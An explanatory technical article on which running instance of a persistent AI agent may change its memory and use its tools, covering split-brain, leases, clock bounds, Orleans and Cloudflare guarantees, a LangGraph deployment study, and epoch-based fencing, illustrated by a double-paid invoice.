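# Who Holds Authority over a Persistent AI Agent's State and Tools When Several Instances Run

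## What a persistent agent keeps, and how two instances of it come to run at once

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and ordinary software carries them out, for example by running code, editing files, sending messages or making payments. The harness is the software that calls the model and passes its requests to the tools. Many agents do one task and then discard everything they learned, but a persistent agent keeps some of it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of research on such systems, defines a persistent agent as one whose behaviour at a given moment depends on state gathered before that moment, beyond the current prompt or task. This definition doesn't depend on whether the agent runs continuously. It includes an assistant that runs once a day and consults the previous day's notes, but excludes a service that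 answers requests around the clock and wipes its state after each one.

Their test has three parts. First, the same agent must be recoverable after an interruption, so that people can hold it accountable for what it did before. Second, it must own durable state that it can change. Third, it must be able to use that state in later action, which excludes notes that nothing ever reads.

The definition separates the agent from the program running it. An *instance* is one running execution of an agent, and the same agent may have no instance, one, or several at a time. *Agent state* is everything durable that shapes what the agent does next. *Authority* is the recognised right to change that state or to act through the agent's tools, and the *controller* is the component or service that decides which instance holds it (a controller may itself run on several machines). These distinctions matter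 only when an agent has more than one instance, because somebody or something must then decide which one holds authority.

### The state that outlives a session

An agent's state includes much more than memory in the everyday sense. The examples and failures in the following table come from the taxonomy of Ding and colleagues.

| Kind of state | Example | How it typically goes wrong |
| :- | :- | :- |
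| Memory | The city in which a user lives | The user moves and the agent goes on using the old city |
| Task records | A purchase completed halfway | The agent resumes a task that somebody has cancelled |
| Permissions | A user's consent to a kind of action | Consent given for one purpose comes to cover another |
| Credentials | A token that opens an outside service | The token outlives the consent behind it |
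| Shared records | A thread that a whole team reads and writes | One bad entry spreads to every reader |
| Records of external effects | An entry for a payment already issued | The agent issues the payment again |

An *external effect*, the last row, is a change outside the agent's own storage, such as a payment or a sent message. The agent keeps a record of a payment, but the payment itself sits with a bank. Restoring the agent from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its state, therefore returns the record to its earlier value without reversing the payment. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit such restores, traces this difficulty to the long-known output commit problem, in which a system that may have to return to an earlier state cannot take back what it has already released. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) compares saving a checkpoint just before an external effect with saving one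 just after, and concludes that neither order alone can keep the agent's records consistent with the outside world.

Researchers have studied some of these matters much more than others. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the operations on state that each one covers, allowing several labels per work. Retrieving state appears in 269 of them and writing it in 200. Only 27 offer any way to roll back decisions that depended on bad state, and none reports how often such a recovery succeeded or what resources it used. They also coded which properties of a stored item each work considers. Authority was the least common, at 72 works, compared with 160 for whether and how the item can change. They use "authority" to mean whatever permits a stored record to influence an action, so the figure is only indirect evidence of how much attention researchers give to a running instance's right to act. Their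 remark on credentials is more relevant to that right. They note that most of the works treat a credential as configuration that an administrator sets at installation, and that almost none considers how a token should expire when the authority behind it lapses, or how to establish afterwards which credential authorized which payment.

Ding and colleagues present their counts as a scoped map, not a census. The labels come from a single pass, though a second coder, working blind on 236 of the works, agreed with the first at a rate of 0.82 on operations and 0.74 on properties. Most of the search rounds targeted work on governance and recovery, which should have inflated the small numbers, so the direction of the finding is fairly safe. One possible objection is that rollback is rare because most agent state is disposable, and a wrong preference can simply be replaced with a right one. Ding and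 colleagues accept this for state that really is ephemeral, but it doesn't apply to an agent that holds the token to a bank account.

### Five ways to start an instance

People use "resume" and "fork" for several different operations. Zhao and Zhao (2026) distinguish them in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, a study of moving an agent between models and machines. Five of these operations matter for authority, and they differ in whether they can produce a second claimant, another instance that presents itself as the same agent.

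A *restart* recreates the process in the same environment. It yields a second claimant only if the first process had not in fact ended.

To *resume* is to reopen a saved session or a queued task. Either a person or a program can mistakenly resume a session that is still running elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, when a user resumes a background session that is still running in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the program connects the user to that session instead of loading a second copy from the saved transcript. Earlier versions refused the request and told the user to attach to the session or stop it. If someone has copied a transcript by hand, so that two other projects hold the same session identifier, the program reports that it cannot find the session rather than opening an arbitrary copy. These rules suit sessions stored on one machine. To resume a session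 on a different machine, developers must copy its transcripts to shared storage, according to the documentation for Anthropic's kit for building agents. Checking the local disk then no longer establishes that nobody else has the session open.

*Migration* replaces an agent's model, harness, host or chat channel while keeping it the same agent. A move to a new host usually leaves a complete copy on the old one. Two instances then run at once if the old host keeps running, or if it drops off the network and reconnects after the new host has taken over. Zhao and Zhao therefore require the old host to stay shut out after the handover, even if it reconnects.

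In *replication*, somebody starts several instances from the same checkpoint at once, so there is always more than one claimant. For example, Zhao and Zhao describe copying an agent's directory to two servers. Both copies contain the same identifier, so the identifier cannot determine which one is the agent. Replication has also become very fast. *DeltaBox* (2026), a system for running agents in isolated environments, holds suspended processes in memory and restores an agent by copying one of them, which takes a few milliseconds. A single command wakes a suspended process, makes as many copies as required and suspends it again. This is meant for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many continuations from the same point. If the same command were used on an agent with live tools, every copy would be a claimant.

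A *fork*, finally, creates a new agent with its own identity and, from that point on, its own private state. In principle, the two agents then don't compete for the old identity. Claude Code, for example, gives a forked session a new identifier and leaves the original intact. But a fork that has the original's bank token can still spend the original's money, even under a new identifier.

### Why silence is ambiguous

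Replication and forking create extra instances deliberately. Most accidental ones begin with a replacement. Suppose a controller normally receives a short signal from an instance every few seconds, and the signals stop. The instance may have crashed, it may have paused with its work intact and ready to continue, or it may still be running normally behind a broken network link. The controller can't distinguish these cases from the missing signals alone.

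In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* made the assumptions behind this explicit. There is no limit on how slowly a process may run or how long a message may take, there are no synchronised clocks, and there is no means of detecting that a process has stopped. One process therefore cannot tell whether another has stopped or is just very slow. From these assumptions they proved a much stronger result, that no protocol can guarantee that a group of processes will ever reach agreement if even one of them may stop without notice. They added that such problems may still be solvable in practice, but that a working system must assume more about timing or place weaker requirements on the solution.

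The usual extra assumption is a timeout, where the controller treats an instance as dead after, say, thirty seconds of silence. Kleppmann (2016), in a critique of a locking algorithm called Redlock, describes timeouts as "just a guess that something is wrong" and lists ways the guess can fail. Some programming languages halt a whole program while they reclaim memory, occasionally for several minutes. A program that uses a disk over a network can be delayed by other users' traffic. An operator can accidentally suspend a process with the SIGSTOP signal, which DeltaBox uses deliberately to keep its processes in reserve. Messages can also be delayed. In one incident at GitHub, packets spent about 90 seconds in the network before they arrived.

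Agent services face the same ambiguity. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about Anthropic's hosted agent service, describes an early design in which the model's harness, the session log and the working environment shared one container, an isolated compartment on a server. Engineers monitored it through a stream of events, in which a harness bug, a lost packet and an offline container all looked alike. Anthropic then moved the session log out of the harness, so that after a failure the service can start a new harness, which reads the log and continues from the last event. This solves the problem of lost work but does not by itself establish that the old harness has stopped, and the easier it is to start a replacement, the less reason anyone has to wait and find out.

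A controller that receives no signal from an instance can therefore make two mistakes. It can wait for an instance that is dead, so that no work gets done, or it can replace one that is still alive, so that two instances run and each has reason to act as the only one. The second outcome is called *split-brain*, a term engineers first used for clusters of servers that lose contact with one another and keep running separately. A longer timeout makes split-brain rarer but lengthens outages, and no finite timeout rules it out unless something also limits the delays. Split-brain can occur even when neither instance is faulty, because the older one is acting on information that was correct when it obtained it.

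A language model usually samples its output at random, and *Safe to Resume?* points out that the same checkpoint can lead to different decisions. The replacement is therefore unlikely to repeat its predecessor's steps exactly. This makes duplicates harder to spot than with conventional programs, where two copies started from the same checkpoint and given the same inputs will often do the same thing.

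### The invoice

The example used from here on is an assistant that handles a small firm's accounts. It keeps a memory file of what suppliers have agreed to and which invoices it has paid. It pays invoices through the firm's bank, using a token the firm issued to it.

1. Instance A takes up an unpaid invoice, checks that it is in charge, and finds that it is.
2. A freezes just before its payment request leaves the machine.
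3. The controller hears nothing from A. It starts instance B from the last checkpoint, in which the invoice is still unpaid.
4. B takes over the assistant's work.
5. A wakes. From its side no time has passed, and its next step is to send the payment.

Having A check once more before it pays would not fix this, because A could still pause after that check. Kleppmann describes the same problem in an ordinary program that holds a lock on a file, which can pause at any point, including between its last check and its write. He adds that the database HBase once had this bug. Even if a program never pauses, the network may delay a request it sent in time until after the handover.

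What happens next depends on what A touches. If A rewrites the whole memory file from the version it read before the freeze, it erases everything B has noted in the meantime. If the two instances keep separate copies, nothing is erased, but the firm now has two histories of its dealings with each supplier and no rule for combining them. Updates can also be lost even when agents are meant to run in parallel. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of problems that developers report, includes a case in the agent toolkit adk-python in which parallel agents' updates did not merge correctly, so some agents' contributions were missing from the final state.

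Zhao and Zhao maintain that copying an agent's memory does not copy its authority, which seems right as a rule about who ought to continue the agent. But the bank checks the agent's token, which is equally valid from A and from B. If the firm revokes the token, both A and B lose access, unless B has received another. Keeping tokens away from the instances does not remove the problem. In Anthropic's hosted service, the harness never handles the credential, because a proxy fetches it from a vault and calls the outside service. But the proxy relies on a token associated with the session, and two harnesses started for one session could presumably both present it.

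The supplier may be paid twice, once by B and once by A, and restoring the assistant again would not return the money. The supplier may also receive nothing, if B finds a note that a payment was under way and leaves it alone, and A never wakes. Claude Code is more exposed to the second risk because it does not rerun an interrupted tool call when it resumes a session, according to Anthropic's documentation. If B does try again, its request may differ slightly from A's, and the bank may not recognise the two as the same payment. *ACRFence* reports experiments in which agents restored from a checkpoint produced different tool calls, which got past mechanisms meant to detect duplicates.

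Who, then, should decide whether A or B may write the file, use the token and pay the supplier? There are five main answers.

- One running instance owns the agent, typically under a lease, a right that lapses unless its holder renews it, and no other instance may act until ownership passes.
- Each tool and data store decides for itself, by comparing a number that rises at every change of owner and refusing requests that carry an old one.
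- A single accepted record of the agent's state decides, and an instance counts as current only if it builds on the latest version of that record.
- A human custodian, the person or organisation entitled to say where the agent runs, appoints the successor.
- Several instances hold authority together, under rules for dividing the work or for merging what each has done.

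## The view that one running instance should own the agent

The simplest answer to the invoice problem is to let one instance own the agent, so that only that instance may write the memory file and pay suppliers.

The strongest argument for a single owner is that it handles requests one at a time. Cloudflare, which hosts other firms' software, offers programs called Durable Objects, each with a permanent name, private storage and a single thread of execution. Cloudflare's *Rules of Durable Objects* gives the example of a seat-booking service that checks whether a seat is free and then books it. All requests for the same event go to the same object, so no other request can come between the check and the booking. The accounts assistant needs the same protection. Suppose a supplier writes to change its bank details just as the firm's owner approves a payment to it. Two instances could record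 the new details and pay the old account at the same moment, whereas a single instance would finish dealing with one message before starting on the other.

A single owner also never has to merge memories. An agent's notes are mostly prose, and if one instance has written that a supplier accepts payment after 60 days and another that it insists on 30, no mechanical rule can reconcile them. When the firm wants to know why the assistant paid somebody at 10:04, it has only one transcript to read. The bank's records wouldn't explain the payment, because they show only which token it used.

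A single owner is unlikely to become a bottleneck for one agent, although people often object that it will. Cloudflare puts the limit of a Durable Object at roughly 500 to 1,000 simple requests a second, and an assistant that waits several seconds for each reply from its model won't come near that limit.

But one owner isn't enough if it does several things at once. In an engineering post, Cloudflare describes a function that reads a counter, adds one and stores the result. Two requests could both read the counter before either had stored a result, and so receive the same number, because the object's single thread turned to the second request while the first was waiting for storage. Cloudflare's remedy, the input gate, holds back new events while an object waits for its storage. However, the gate stays open while the object waits for an outside service, and an agent spends most of its working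 time waiting for outside services. An assistant could read an invoice as unpaid, take up a second message about the same invoice while waiting for the model, and pay it twice, even with no other instance running. The argument from order therefore supports one owner that works through a queue, or at least one that marks an invoice as in progress before it turns to anything else.

### How a lease passes ownership on

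An instance that stops running must not own the agent forever. The standard solution is a lease, which expires. It comes from *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), which dealt with workstations that kept local copies of files from a shared server. A workstation with a lease on a file could use its copy without asking the server again. The server allowed changes to the file only after each leaseholder had agreed or its lease had expired. The steps are much the same for an agent, except that several workstations could hold leases on one file, while an agent needs an exclusive lease so that only one instance may act.

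1. **Request.** Instance A asks the controller for the lease and notes the time on its own clock.
2. **Grant.** If nobody else holds the lease, the controller records A as the holder, starts a timer of L seconds and replies.
3. **Renewal.** A asks for an extension before the time is up, and the controller restarts its timer.
4. **Lapse.** If A gets no extension, it must stop acting by its own clock. The controller doesn't have to reach it.
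5. **New grant.** Once the controller's timer has run out, the controller may grant the lease to B.

The fourth step distinguishes a lease from an ordinary lock. A dead holder can't block the agent indefinitely, and a holder cut off from the network stops on its own. An instance can also give the lease back early before a planned shutdown, so the handover takes hardly any time. If the controller crashes and loses its record of leases, it can wait for the longest term it ever grants before issuing new ones, as Gray and Cheriton suggested for their file server. Replicating the controller could shorten this wait, but replication brings its own difficulties.

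Often several instances are ready to take over, and the procedure that picks one is called leader election. A lease makes this simple because all the candidates request it, the controller grants it to one, and the others try again later. The controller must check that the lease is free and record the new holder in a single indivisible step, or two candidates could both find it free. An election without a lease picks a new owner, but the former owner can keep acting until it is notified that it has been replaced.

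### The clock condition

The controller and the holder each time the lease on their own clock. If the controller's clock runs fast and the clock of the holder, A, runs slow, the controller may give the lease to B before it has expired on A's clock. According to Gray and Cheriton, the opposite errors only cause extra messages. They shorten the holder's term by the time the grant takes to arrive, plus an allowance for uncertainty between the clocks. At minimum, they require every clock to drift at a known, bounded rate, which lets the controller state the lease as a duration instead of a time of day.

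This minimum is enough to calculate an exact deadline. If no clock gains or loses more than r seconds per true second, then in t true seconds a clock advances by between (1 − r)t and (1 + r)t seconds.

- The controller waits L seconds on its own clock. If that clock is as fast as the bound allows, only L/(1 + r) true seconds have passed.
- The holder stops after H seconds on its own clock. If that clock is as slow as the bound allows, H/(1 − r) true seconds have passed.
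- The holder must stop first, so H/(1 − r) ≤ L/(1 + r), which gives H ≤ L(1 − r)/(1 + r).

The holder counts its lease from the moment it sends the request. The controller can't start its timer until the request arrives, so any network delay makes the holder give up the lease early, which is safe. If the holder counted from the reply's arrival instead, it could act on a lease that had already expired. For example, if the reply spent 90 seconds in the network, as packets did in the GitHub incident, a 30-second lease would have expired before the reply arrived.

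With L = 30 and r = 0.001, the holder must stop within 30 × 0.999/1.001, or about 29.94 seconds. An error of 0.001 is a generous allowance for ordinary drift, since it would put a clock off by 86 seconds after a day, yet it shortens the holder's time by only 0.06 seconds. This margin doesn't protect against a clock whose error exceeds r. Some clocks stop while a machine is suspended, and an instance that relies on one may wake after an hour and calculate that most of its lease remains.

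### How long the agent goes without an owner

In a timed version of the invoice example, the controller grants A a 30-second lease at 0 seconds, and A freezes at 5 seconds, before its first renewal. When its timer runs out at 30 seconds, the controller starts B from the checkpoint, and B takes over at 32 seconds. A wakes at 41 seconds.

The agent had no working owner for 27 seconds, from second 5 to second 32. For 25 of those seconds A's lease was still valid, so the controller could not replace A without violating the lease. Starting B took the other two. An instance that renews regularly still has most of its lease left when it freezes. With a 30-second lease renewed every 10 seconds, about 20 to 30 seconds remain.

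Lease length involves the same trade-off as any timeout. In the table, as before, A freezes for 5 seconds and B takes 2 seconds to start.

| Length of lease | Time without an owner if A never wakes | If A wakes at 13 s | If A wakes at 41 s |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10 s | 7 s | B is already in charge | B is already in charge |
| 30 s | 27 s | A still holds the lease | B is already in charge |
| 60 s | 57 s | A still holds the lease | A still holds the lease |

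With a 10-second lease, a harmless eight-second freeze produces a second instance. A 60-second lease would have avoided the takeover in the example, but the firm would wait nearly a minute for a replacement whenever an instance really died.

Gray and Cheriton favoured short leases. Using measurements from V, the distributed system they worked on at Stanford, they calculated that a 10-second lease would cut the messages needed to keep file copies consistent by 90% compared with using no leases. The total load on the server would then be only 4.5% higher than if leases never ran out, so longer leases could reduce it little further. That reasoning doesn't transfer well to agents. When a lease lapsed in their system, the workstation only had to ask the server once more before using the file, but when an agent's lease lapses, the controller may abandon a half-finished task and start a second instance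 that makes different decisions. Renewal messages also use almost no resources compared with a call to a language model. An agent that makes payments should probably have a longer lease than the traffic alone would justify, and the firm should accept the longer outages that result.

Agents also often pause for good reasons. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* lists waits of up to minutes for a model's reply, up to hours for a tool's result and up to days for a human approval. An instance that renewed its lease only between steps would keep losing it, so renewal has to run in the background while the agent works. But the background task may keep renewing the lease after the main program has hung. The controller then treats the owner as healthy and never replaces it, while the invoices pile up. Developers can reduce this risk by making renewal depend on progress, for instance by letting the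 lease lapse once a step exceeds its own time limit.

### Why the clock condition does not save the payment

The condition doesn't cover the gap between A's last check and its payment. Just before A froze, it found about 25 seconds left on its lease. When it wakes at 41 seconds, it sends the payment without reading its clock again, so even an accurate clock doesn't prevent the payment. The derivation gives the latest moment at which a holder must stop, but it assumes the holder is running at that moment and can stop.

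A could keep a margin by refusing to start a payment with less than, say, 10 seconds left on its lease. This helps with short pauses and slow networks, but it would not have helped in the example, where A had 25 seconds left and froze for 36. A margin is only safe if it exceeds the longest possible pause plus the longest possible network delay. Those limits are unknown, which is also why silence from an instance is ambiguous.

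The 1989 file system was less exposed to this danger because the server that granted the leases also stored the files. A late write had to go through that server, which could hold it back until the other leaseholders agreed or their leases ran out. A bank has no part in the lease between the controller and A. It could refuse A's late request if it could recognise a former owner, but then the decision would be shared between the owner and the tool, in this case the bank.

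### How Orleans and Cloudflare assign the owner

Many developers let a platform choose the owner. Orleans, Microsoft's framework for programs that run across many servers, uses *virtual actors*, which Microsoft calls grains. A virtual actor has a permanent name, and callers can treat it as always present, although Orleans loads it into a server's memory only when it has work to do. Each loaded copy is called an activation and corresponds to an instance of an agent. A directory records which server holds the activation, so every call to the name reaches the same copy.

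Microsoft's *Orleans grain directory* promises at most one activation of a grain at a time, but concedes that the built-in directory allowed "occasional duplicate activation when the cluster is unstable". The servers' records in that directory agreed only eventually. Orleans 9.0 replaced it with a stricter directory, which Microsoft later described. Each change in the set of live servers produces a new numbered member list, and every directory request includes the number of the caller's list. If the numbers differ, the servers synchronise before they proceed. When responsibility for part of the directory moves, the old server seals that part and takes a snapshot, which the new server loads before it answers any requests. After a crash there is no snapshot, so the new server queries all the live servers for the grains they hold.

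This prevents two servers from registering the same grain because one of them has an outdated list, but it can't establish whether a server that isn't responding has stopped. According to Microsoft's *Cluster management in Orleans*, servers probe one another every 10 seconds by default, and declaring one dead requires two votes and typically takes about 15 seconds. Microsoft's guidance on failures explains that calls to the grains on that server may time out until then, and that the next call to a grain afterwards loads it on another server. To avoid declaring a working server dead, a server also monitors its own health and can ask another server to repeat a probe.

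A running server can still be listed as dead by mistake. The protocol handles this by making the listing binding, so all the other servers stop communicating with that server even if it is running. It shuts itself down when it reads its own status in the shared table. Until then, an old activation and its replacement can both be running. The damage inside the cluster is limited because no other server will communicate with the server listed as dead. But a payment to a bank doesn't pass through the cluster, so the protocol would not intercept it.

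Microsoft states that Orleans servers keep working when they can't reach the table, so that a storage fault doesn't bring down the whole application. But a server that can't reach the table also can't read that it has been marked dead. Under a lease, the same server would have to stop at its deadline, even if it was healthy and nobody had replaced it.

Cloudflare's agents are Durable Objects. An agent's name is its address, and every web request, email or scheduled alarm for that name goes to the same object. After about two minutes without work, the object goes to sleep, and the next event wakes it with its stored state intact. Cloudflare guarantees that only one instance with a given identity runs at once anywhere in the world. But according to Cloudflare's *Known issues*, as updated in August 2026, the platform enforces this only when an object starts handling a new event and when it accesses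 its storage. During a long event, another instance may replace the object. If the old object then accesses storage, it receives an error, but if it finishes without doing so, it may never detect that it had been replaced.

An agent that has been replaced can therefore keep running until it next accesses storage, for example during a long wait for a model to respond. A network fault or a software update can cause the replacement. Switching on live logs counts as an update, so someone who opens the logs to find out why an agent is stuck may cause it to be replaced.

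Cloudflare's *output gate* also gives the payment some protection. It holds back an object's outgoing messages until any pending writes to storage are confirmed. If a write fails, the platform discards the messages and restarts the object. Suppose the assistant always stores a note such as "paying invoice 114" immediately before it calls the bank. If B has replaced A in the meantime, A's write should fail and the payment request should be discarded. This is far better than checking a lease some time earlier, because the check happens when the request is about to leave. Reading a value before the payment might not work, because Durable Objects keep recently used data in memory and can return it without contacting storage.

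Even so, there is a gap between when the write is confirmed and when the request reaches the bank. Developers can also switch the gate off for individual writes to gain speed. And if the object shuts down while the bank is processing the request, it loses the open connection, so B finds the note but can't tell from it whether the supplier has the money.

### Whether the next owner inherits anything

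Ownership is of little use to B if A's memory was lost when A stopped. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often this happens. It studies agents written with LangGraph, a widely used open-source framework, and deployed in containers. LangGraph saves conversations and resumes interrupted work, but container platforms discard the files inside a container when they replace it. The paper uses the documentation of both to derive 14 guarantees that a deployment must provide for an agent to keep working through ordinary restarts and updates.

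The researchers started with 225,367 GitHub repositories that mention LangGraph. They kept Python projects with at least 10 stars that used the framework and included a container deployment, then read the code by hand and excluded projects that didn't run their own agent or that bundled several unrelated agents. This left 433 systems, of which 265 were designed to carry state from one request to the next. Restarting the process erased that state in 99 of the 265 (37.4%), and replacing the container erased it in 110 (41.5%). Of the 99, 77 had no permanent store, and the other 22 had one but didn't save the agent's state to it.

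Saved state is not enough if no instance resumes the unfinished work. Of 61 systems that ran agents as background tasks, 54 had no way to resume an interrupted run, even though 28 of those 54 preserved their state across a restart. In one of those 28, B could read A's whole memory file and still leave the invoice half-paid.

Planned shutdowns were also a problem. LangGraph's production server gives running work up to 180 seconds to finish, but Docker, the most common container software, kills a process 10 seconds after sending it a stop signal unless the developer changes the setting. All eight deployments that Mastouri and colleagues could assess kept the 10-second default. An owner killed this way may not have time to finish its step and release its lease, in which case recovering from a routine update takes as long as recovering from a crash.

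These figures come mainly from reading code, so Mastouri and colleagues also ran 12 of the systems and forced restarts, kills and replacements. Of the 16 failures they had predicted, 14 occurred. Of their eight predictions that a guarantee would hold, seven proved correct and one test was inconclusive. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds because they counted a guarantee as broken only when they had positive evidence. This reasoning is mostly persuasive, but the two predicted failures that didn't occur were both in a system whose downloaded software contained safeguards missing from its repository, and other systems may have hidden safeguards too. The sample also consists of public projects, many of which are presumably run less carefully than a bank's or an insurer's systems.

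Developers do notice these problems. Mastouri and colleagues found 122 repairs in 63 repositories, most often to interrupted runs (23) and to state lost on restart (19). Only 80 of the 122 fully restored the guarantee. Repairs to saved state usually succeeded (32 of 39), since a developer can add a database alone. Handovers were harder to repair. Of the 13 repairs that tried to let running work finish before a shutdown, 11 left the 10-second limit in place. Eight of the repairs to interrupted runs reported the interruption but did not resume the work.

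The study covers 19 systems that kept state and deliberately ran several copies of the program. In three of them, the copies didn't all have access to the same state, so what the agent remembered could depend on which copy answered. The study does not measure how often two instances of one agent ran at once by accident.

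## The view that each tool and data store should check who is current

A lease can't stop A's payment at 41 seconds, because A froze after its last check and hasn't detected that B has taken over. A check at the payment tool happens after any such pause or network delay. This is the argument for having each tool and data store check whether the sender of a request still holds authority.

Such a check doesn't depend on clocks, so the tool would refuse A whether A had frozen for 36 seconds or a week. The controller still needs a lease to determine when it may start B, but a badly chosen lease then causes needless takeovers or longer outages instead of a double payment.

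### How an epoch shuts out an old instance

An *epoch* is a number that rises each time authority passes to a new holder. *Fencing* means refusing requests from an instance that no longer holds authority, even if it is still running.

1. When the controller gives authority to an instance, it adds one to a stored number and hands the result to that instance as its epoch.
2. The instance attaches its epoch to every request that would change something.
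3. Each tool stores m, the highest epoch it has received for this agent.
4. When a request arrives with epoch e, the tool refuses it if e < m. Otherwise the tool sets m to e and carries out the request.

The numbers must never go backwards. If somebody restored the controller from an old backup, it could issue epoch 8 twice, and no tool could tell the two holders apart. A tool that lost m in a restart would start accepting epoch 7 again. Each tool must also compare the numbers and make the change in a single indivisible step. Otherwise it could approve A's request while m was still 7, pause, carry out B's request under epoch 8, and then finish A's.

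### From Google's locks to coding agents

Google's engineers met this problem in ordinary servers. Their Chubby service lets one program among many take a lock, usually to become the leader of a group and often for hours or days. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how a request from one lock holder can arrive after another program has taken the lock. Chubby's locks can't prevent this because they are advisory, meaning that holding the lock on a file doesn't keep other programs out of the file. Google rejected stricter locks, partly because Chubby often protects data that other services store, and those services would have needed extensive changes.

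Chubby instead gives the lock's holder a *sequencer*, a short string containing the lock's name, the mode in which it is held, and a number that rises each time the lock goes from free to held. The holder sends the string with its requests, and the receiving server checks whether it is still valid. In the simplest version Burrows describes, the holder sends only one extra number with each write, and the file server needs a single added if-statement to reject any number lower than the current one.

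For servers that nobody had adapted, Chubby offered a *lock-delay*. If a holder failed or became unreachable, Chubby withheld the lock from everyone else for up to another minute. In the invoice example, a one-minute delay would have kept B from taking over until 90 seconds. A's payment at 41 seconds would have gone through first, and B could have found it on the bank's statement. Burrows calls the lock-delay imperfect, which seems fair. The firm would have waited an extra minute for a working assistant, and a payment that left A at 4 seconds and spent 90 seconds in the network, as packets did at GitHub, would still have arrived after B took the lock.

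Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, made the rising number central to his criticism of Redlock and called it a fencing token. In his example, one client receives token 33 and pauses until its lease has expired. A second client receives token 34 and writes to a file store, which then rejects the first client's late write with token 33. Redlock gives each lock a random value, which doesn't show which of two locks came later. Kleppmann also distinguishes locks that save work from locks that prevent damage. Fencing is hardly worth the trouble if two instances of the accounts assistant both summarise an email, since the firm only pays for a few extra model calls, but it matters when both can pay an invoice.

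Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed Redlock, replied the next day on his blog as antirez (2016). He pointed out that a client can use any expiring lock too late. He also argued that people need a lock most when they have no other way to control the resource it protects, so a store that can already reject the loser of a race has little need for a strong lock. He proposed using Redlock's random values instead of rising numbers. A program would write its value to the resource and later save its changes only if that value was still there.

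The random value usually works, but it can let an old owner shut out the current one because it doesn't show which is newer. Suppose A freezes before writing its value, and B writes its own and starts work. If A then wakes and overwrites B's value, B's next save fails. A store that compares epochs would not let epoch 7 replace epoch 8. The point about strong locks is better, because a fence does reduce how much depends on the lock. But without any lock, A and B would both work through every invoice, and the store would discard half of their work.

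Sanfilippo's most serious objection is that many locks guard outside services or even physical objects, which can't compare tokens. Kleppmann conceded in an update that the reply made some good points, but he kept his conclusion. According to *The Redlock Algorithm*, an undated guide on Sanfilippo's website, both men agree that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees where the resource supports them. Sanfilippo's original reply was much less favorable, calling the token "unrealistic" as a solution. The two still disagree about how many resources support fencing tokens, and many of an agent's tools are other companies' services.

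*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a long technical review, applies the argument to agents that write software. A lease determines which worker should have a task and when the controller may reassign it, but not whose changes count. The review therefore requires that only a worker holding the current epoch may commit a change at a protected boundary, and that the boundary must reject a replaced worker even if it is still running. For a coding agent, these boundaries include the latest version of a code branch, the ledger of tasks, and the software that calls outside services. It isn't enough for the scheduler to check before it assigns work, because the fault lies in the scheduler's own information about which workers are alive.

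Jarmak attaches the epoch to a piece of work instead of a whole agent. When the same owner retries a task, the attempt gets a new number but the epoch stays the same. The epoch rises when the task goes to another worker. The accounts firm could then reassign one stuck invoice without replacing the assistant, although the shared memory file would need its own epoch. A request with a current epoch must still pass the usual checks, so B's epoch of 8 is no reason to let it pay the wrong account.

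Kleppmann and Jarmak differ on where to keep the number. Kleppmann doubted that a counter on one Redis server would be enough, because the server may fail, and thought that generating tokens would probably require a consensus algorithm, in which several machines agree on each value. Jarmak considers a single durable database sufficient for a modest fleet. Both can be right, because a database that goes down prevents new takeovers but won't issue a wrong epoch as long as it keeps its data.

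The case for fencing agents rests on the order of events and on precedents such as Chubby. Jarmak does not measure how often a replaced agent makes a late change, and cites Chubby only as a source of the principle.

### The order of takeover

In the invoice example, A holds epoch 7 and B holds epoch 8. Suppose the payment tool compares epochs itself. If B has already sent it a request, the tool has stored 8 and refuses A's payment at 41 seconds. But B may have spent its first few seconds reading email, in which case the highest epoch the tool has stored is still 7. The tool then accepts A's payment, and B later pays the supplier again.

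Burrows gives servers a choice between checking a sequencer against up-to-date information from Chubby and checking it against the most recent one they have received. The first option removes this gap, but the server has to stay in contact with the lock service. Most tools will probably just store the highest number, so B must deliver the new epoch before it does anything else. The safe order is:

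1. B obtains epoch 8 from the controller.
2. B sends epoch 8 to every tool and data store that the agent can change, and waits for each to confirm it.
3. B reads the agent's state and asks each tool which of the agent's requests have finished and which are still in progress.
4. B starts to act.

The second step must come before the third because that order leaves only two possibilities for any request from A. If the request reaches a tool before epoch 8 does, the tool accepts it, and B finds it when reading the tool's records. If the request arrives afterwards, the tool refuses it.

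If B checks the invoice before raising the epoch instead of after, the supplier can be paid twice even though every tool follows its rule. Suppose A wakes early. B reads at 33 seconds that the invoice is unpaid, A pays it at 34, B raises the epoch at 35, and B pays it again at 36.

B should also raise the epoch everywhere before it reads anything, because the memory file is partly a copy of what other systems hold. If B fenced the memory file and read it while the payment tool was still at epoch 7, A could make a payment but not record it, and B would start with a wrong list of unpaid invoices.

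Requests still in progress need separate attention because a tool may accept a request some time before it takes effect. In a local demonstration, Jarmak killed a worker after it had requested an external change but before it had saved a record of completion. A simple recovery procedure sent the request again and reported success. A guarded procedure did not resend it, kept the original marked as unresolved, and stopped so that someone could investigate. This was a single trial, so it illustrates the danger but not how often it occurs.

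If B can't reach one of the tools, it has to put off using that tool, and any work that depends on it, until it can. A tool that is down can therefore delay a takeover, which is a drawback of this view. If B fails halfway through the takeover, the controller gives epoch 9 to a third instance, which starts again from the second step. Nothing has to be undone first, because epoch numbers only increase.

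Chubby follows much the same order when its own leading server fails. The new leader first picks a new epoch and rejects calls that carry an older one. It then rebuilds its record of sessions and locks before allowing ordinary operations. Burrows writes that this failover code runs far less often than the rest and has been "a rich source of interesting bugs". Jarmak recommends testing agent schedulers in the same situations, such as when a result arrives after reassignment or a controller restarts during active work.

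### Services that don't compare epochs

A bank is unlikely to compare epochs for one customer's assistant. The firm can instead route all the assistant's payment requests through a proxy, a program that compares their epochs and forwards those that pass. Jarmak allows for such a gateway where the target can't do the check. An instance that can reach the bank with its own token bypasses the proxy and isn't fenced. If the firm runs several copies of the proxy, they must share one stored epoch, or A could reach a copy that still has 7.

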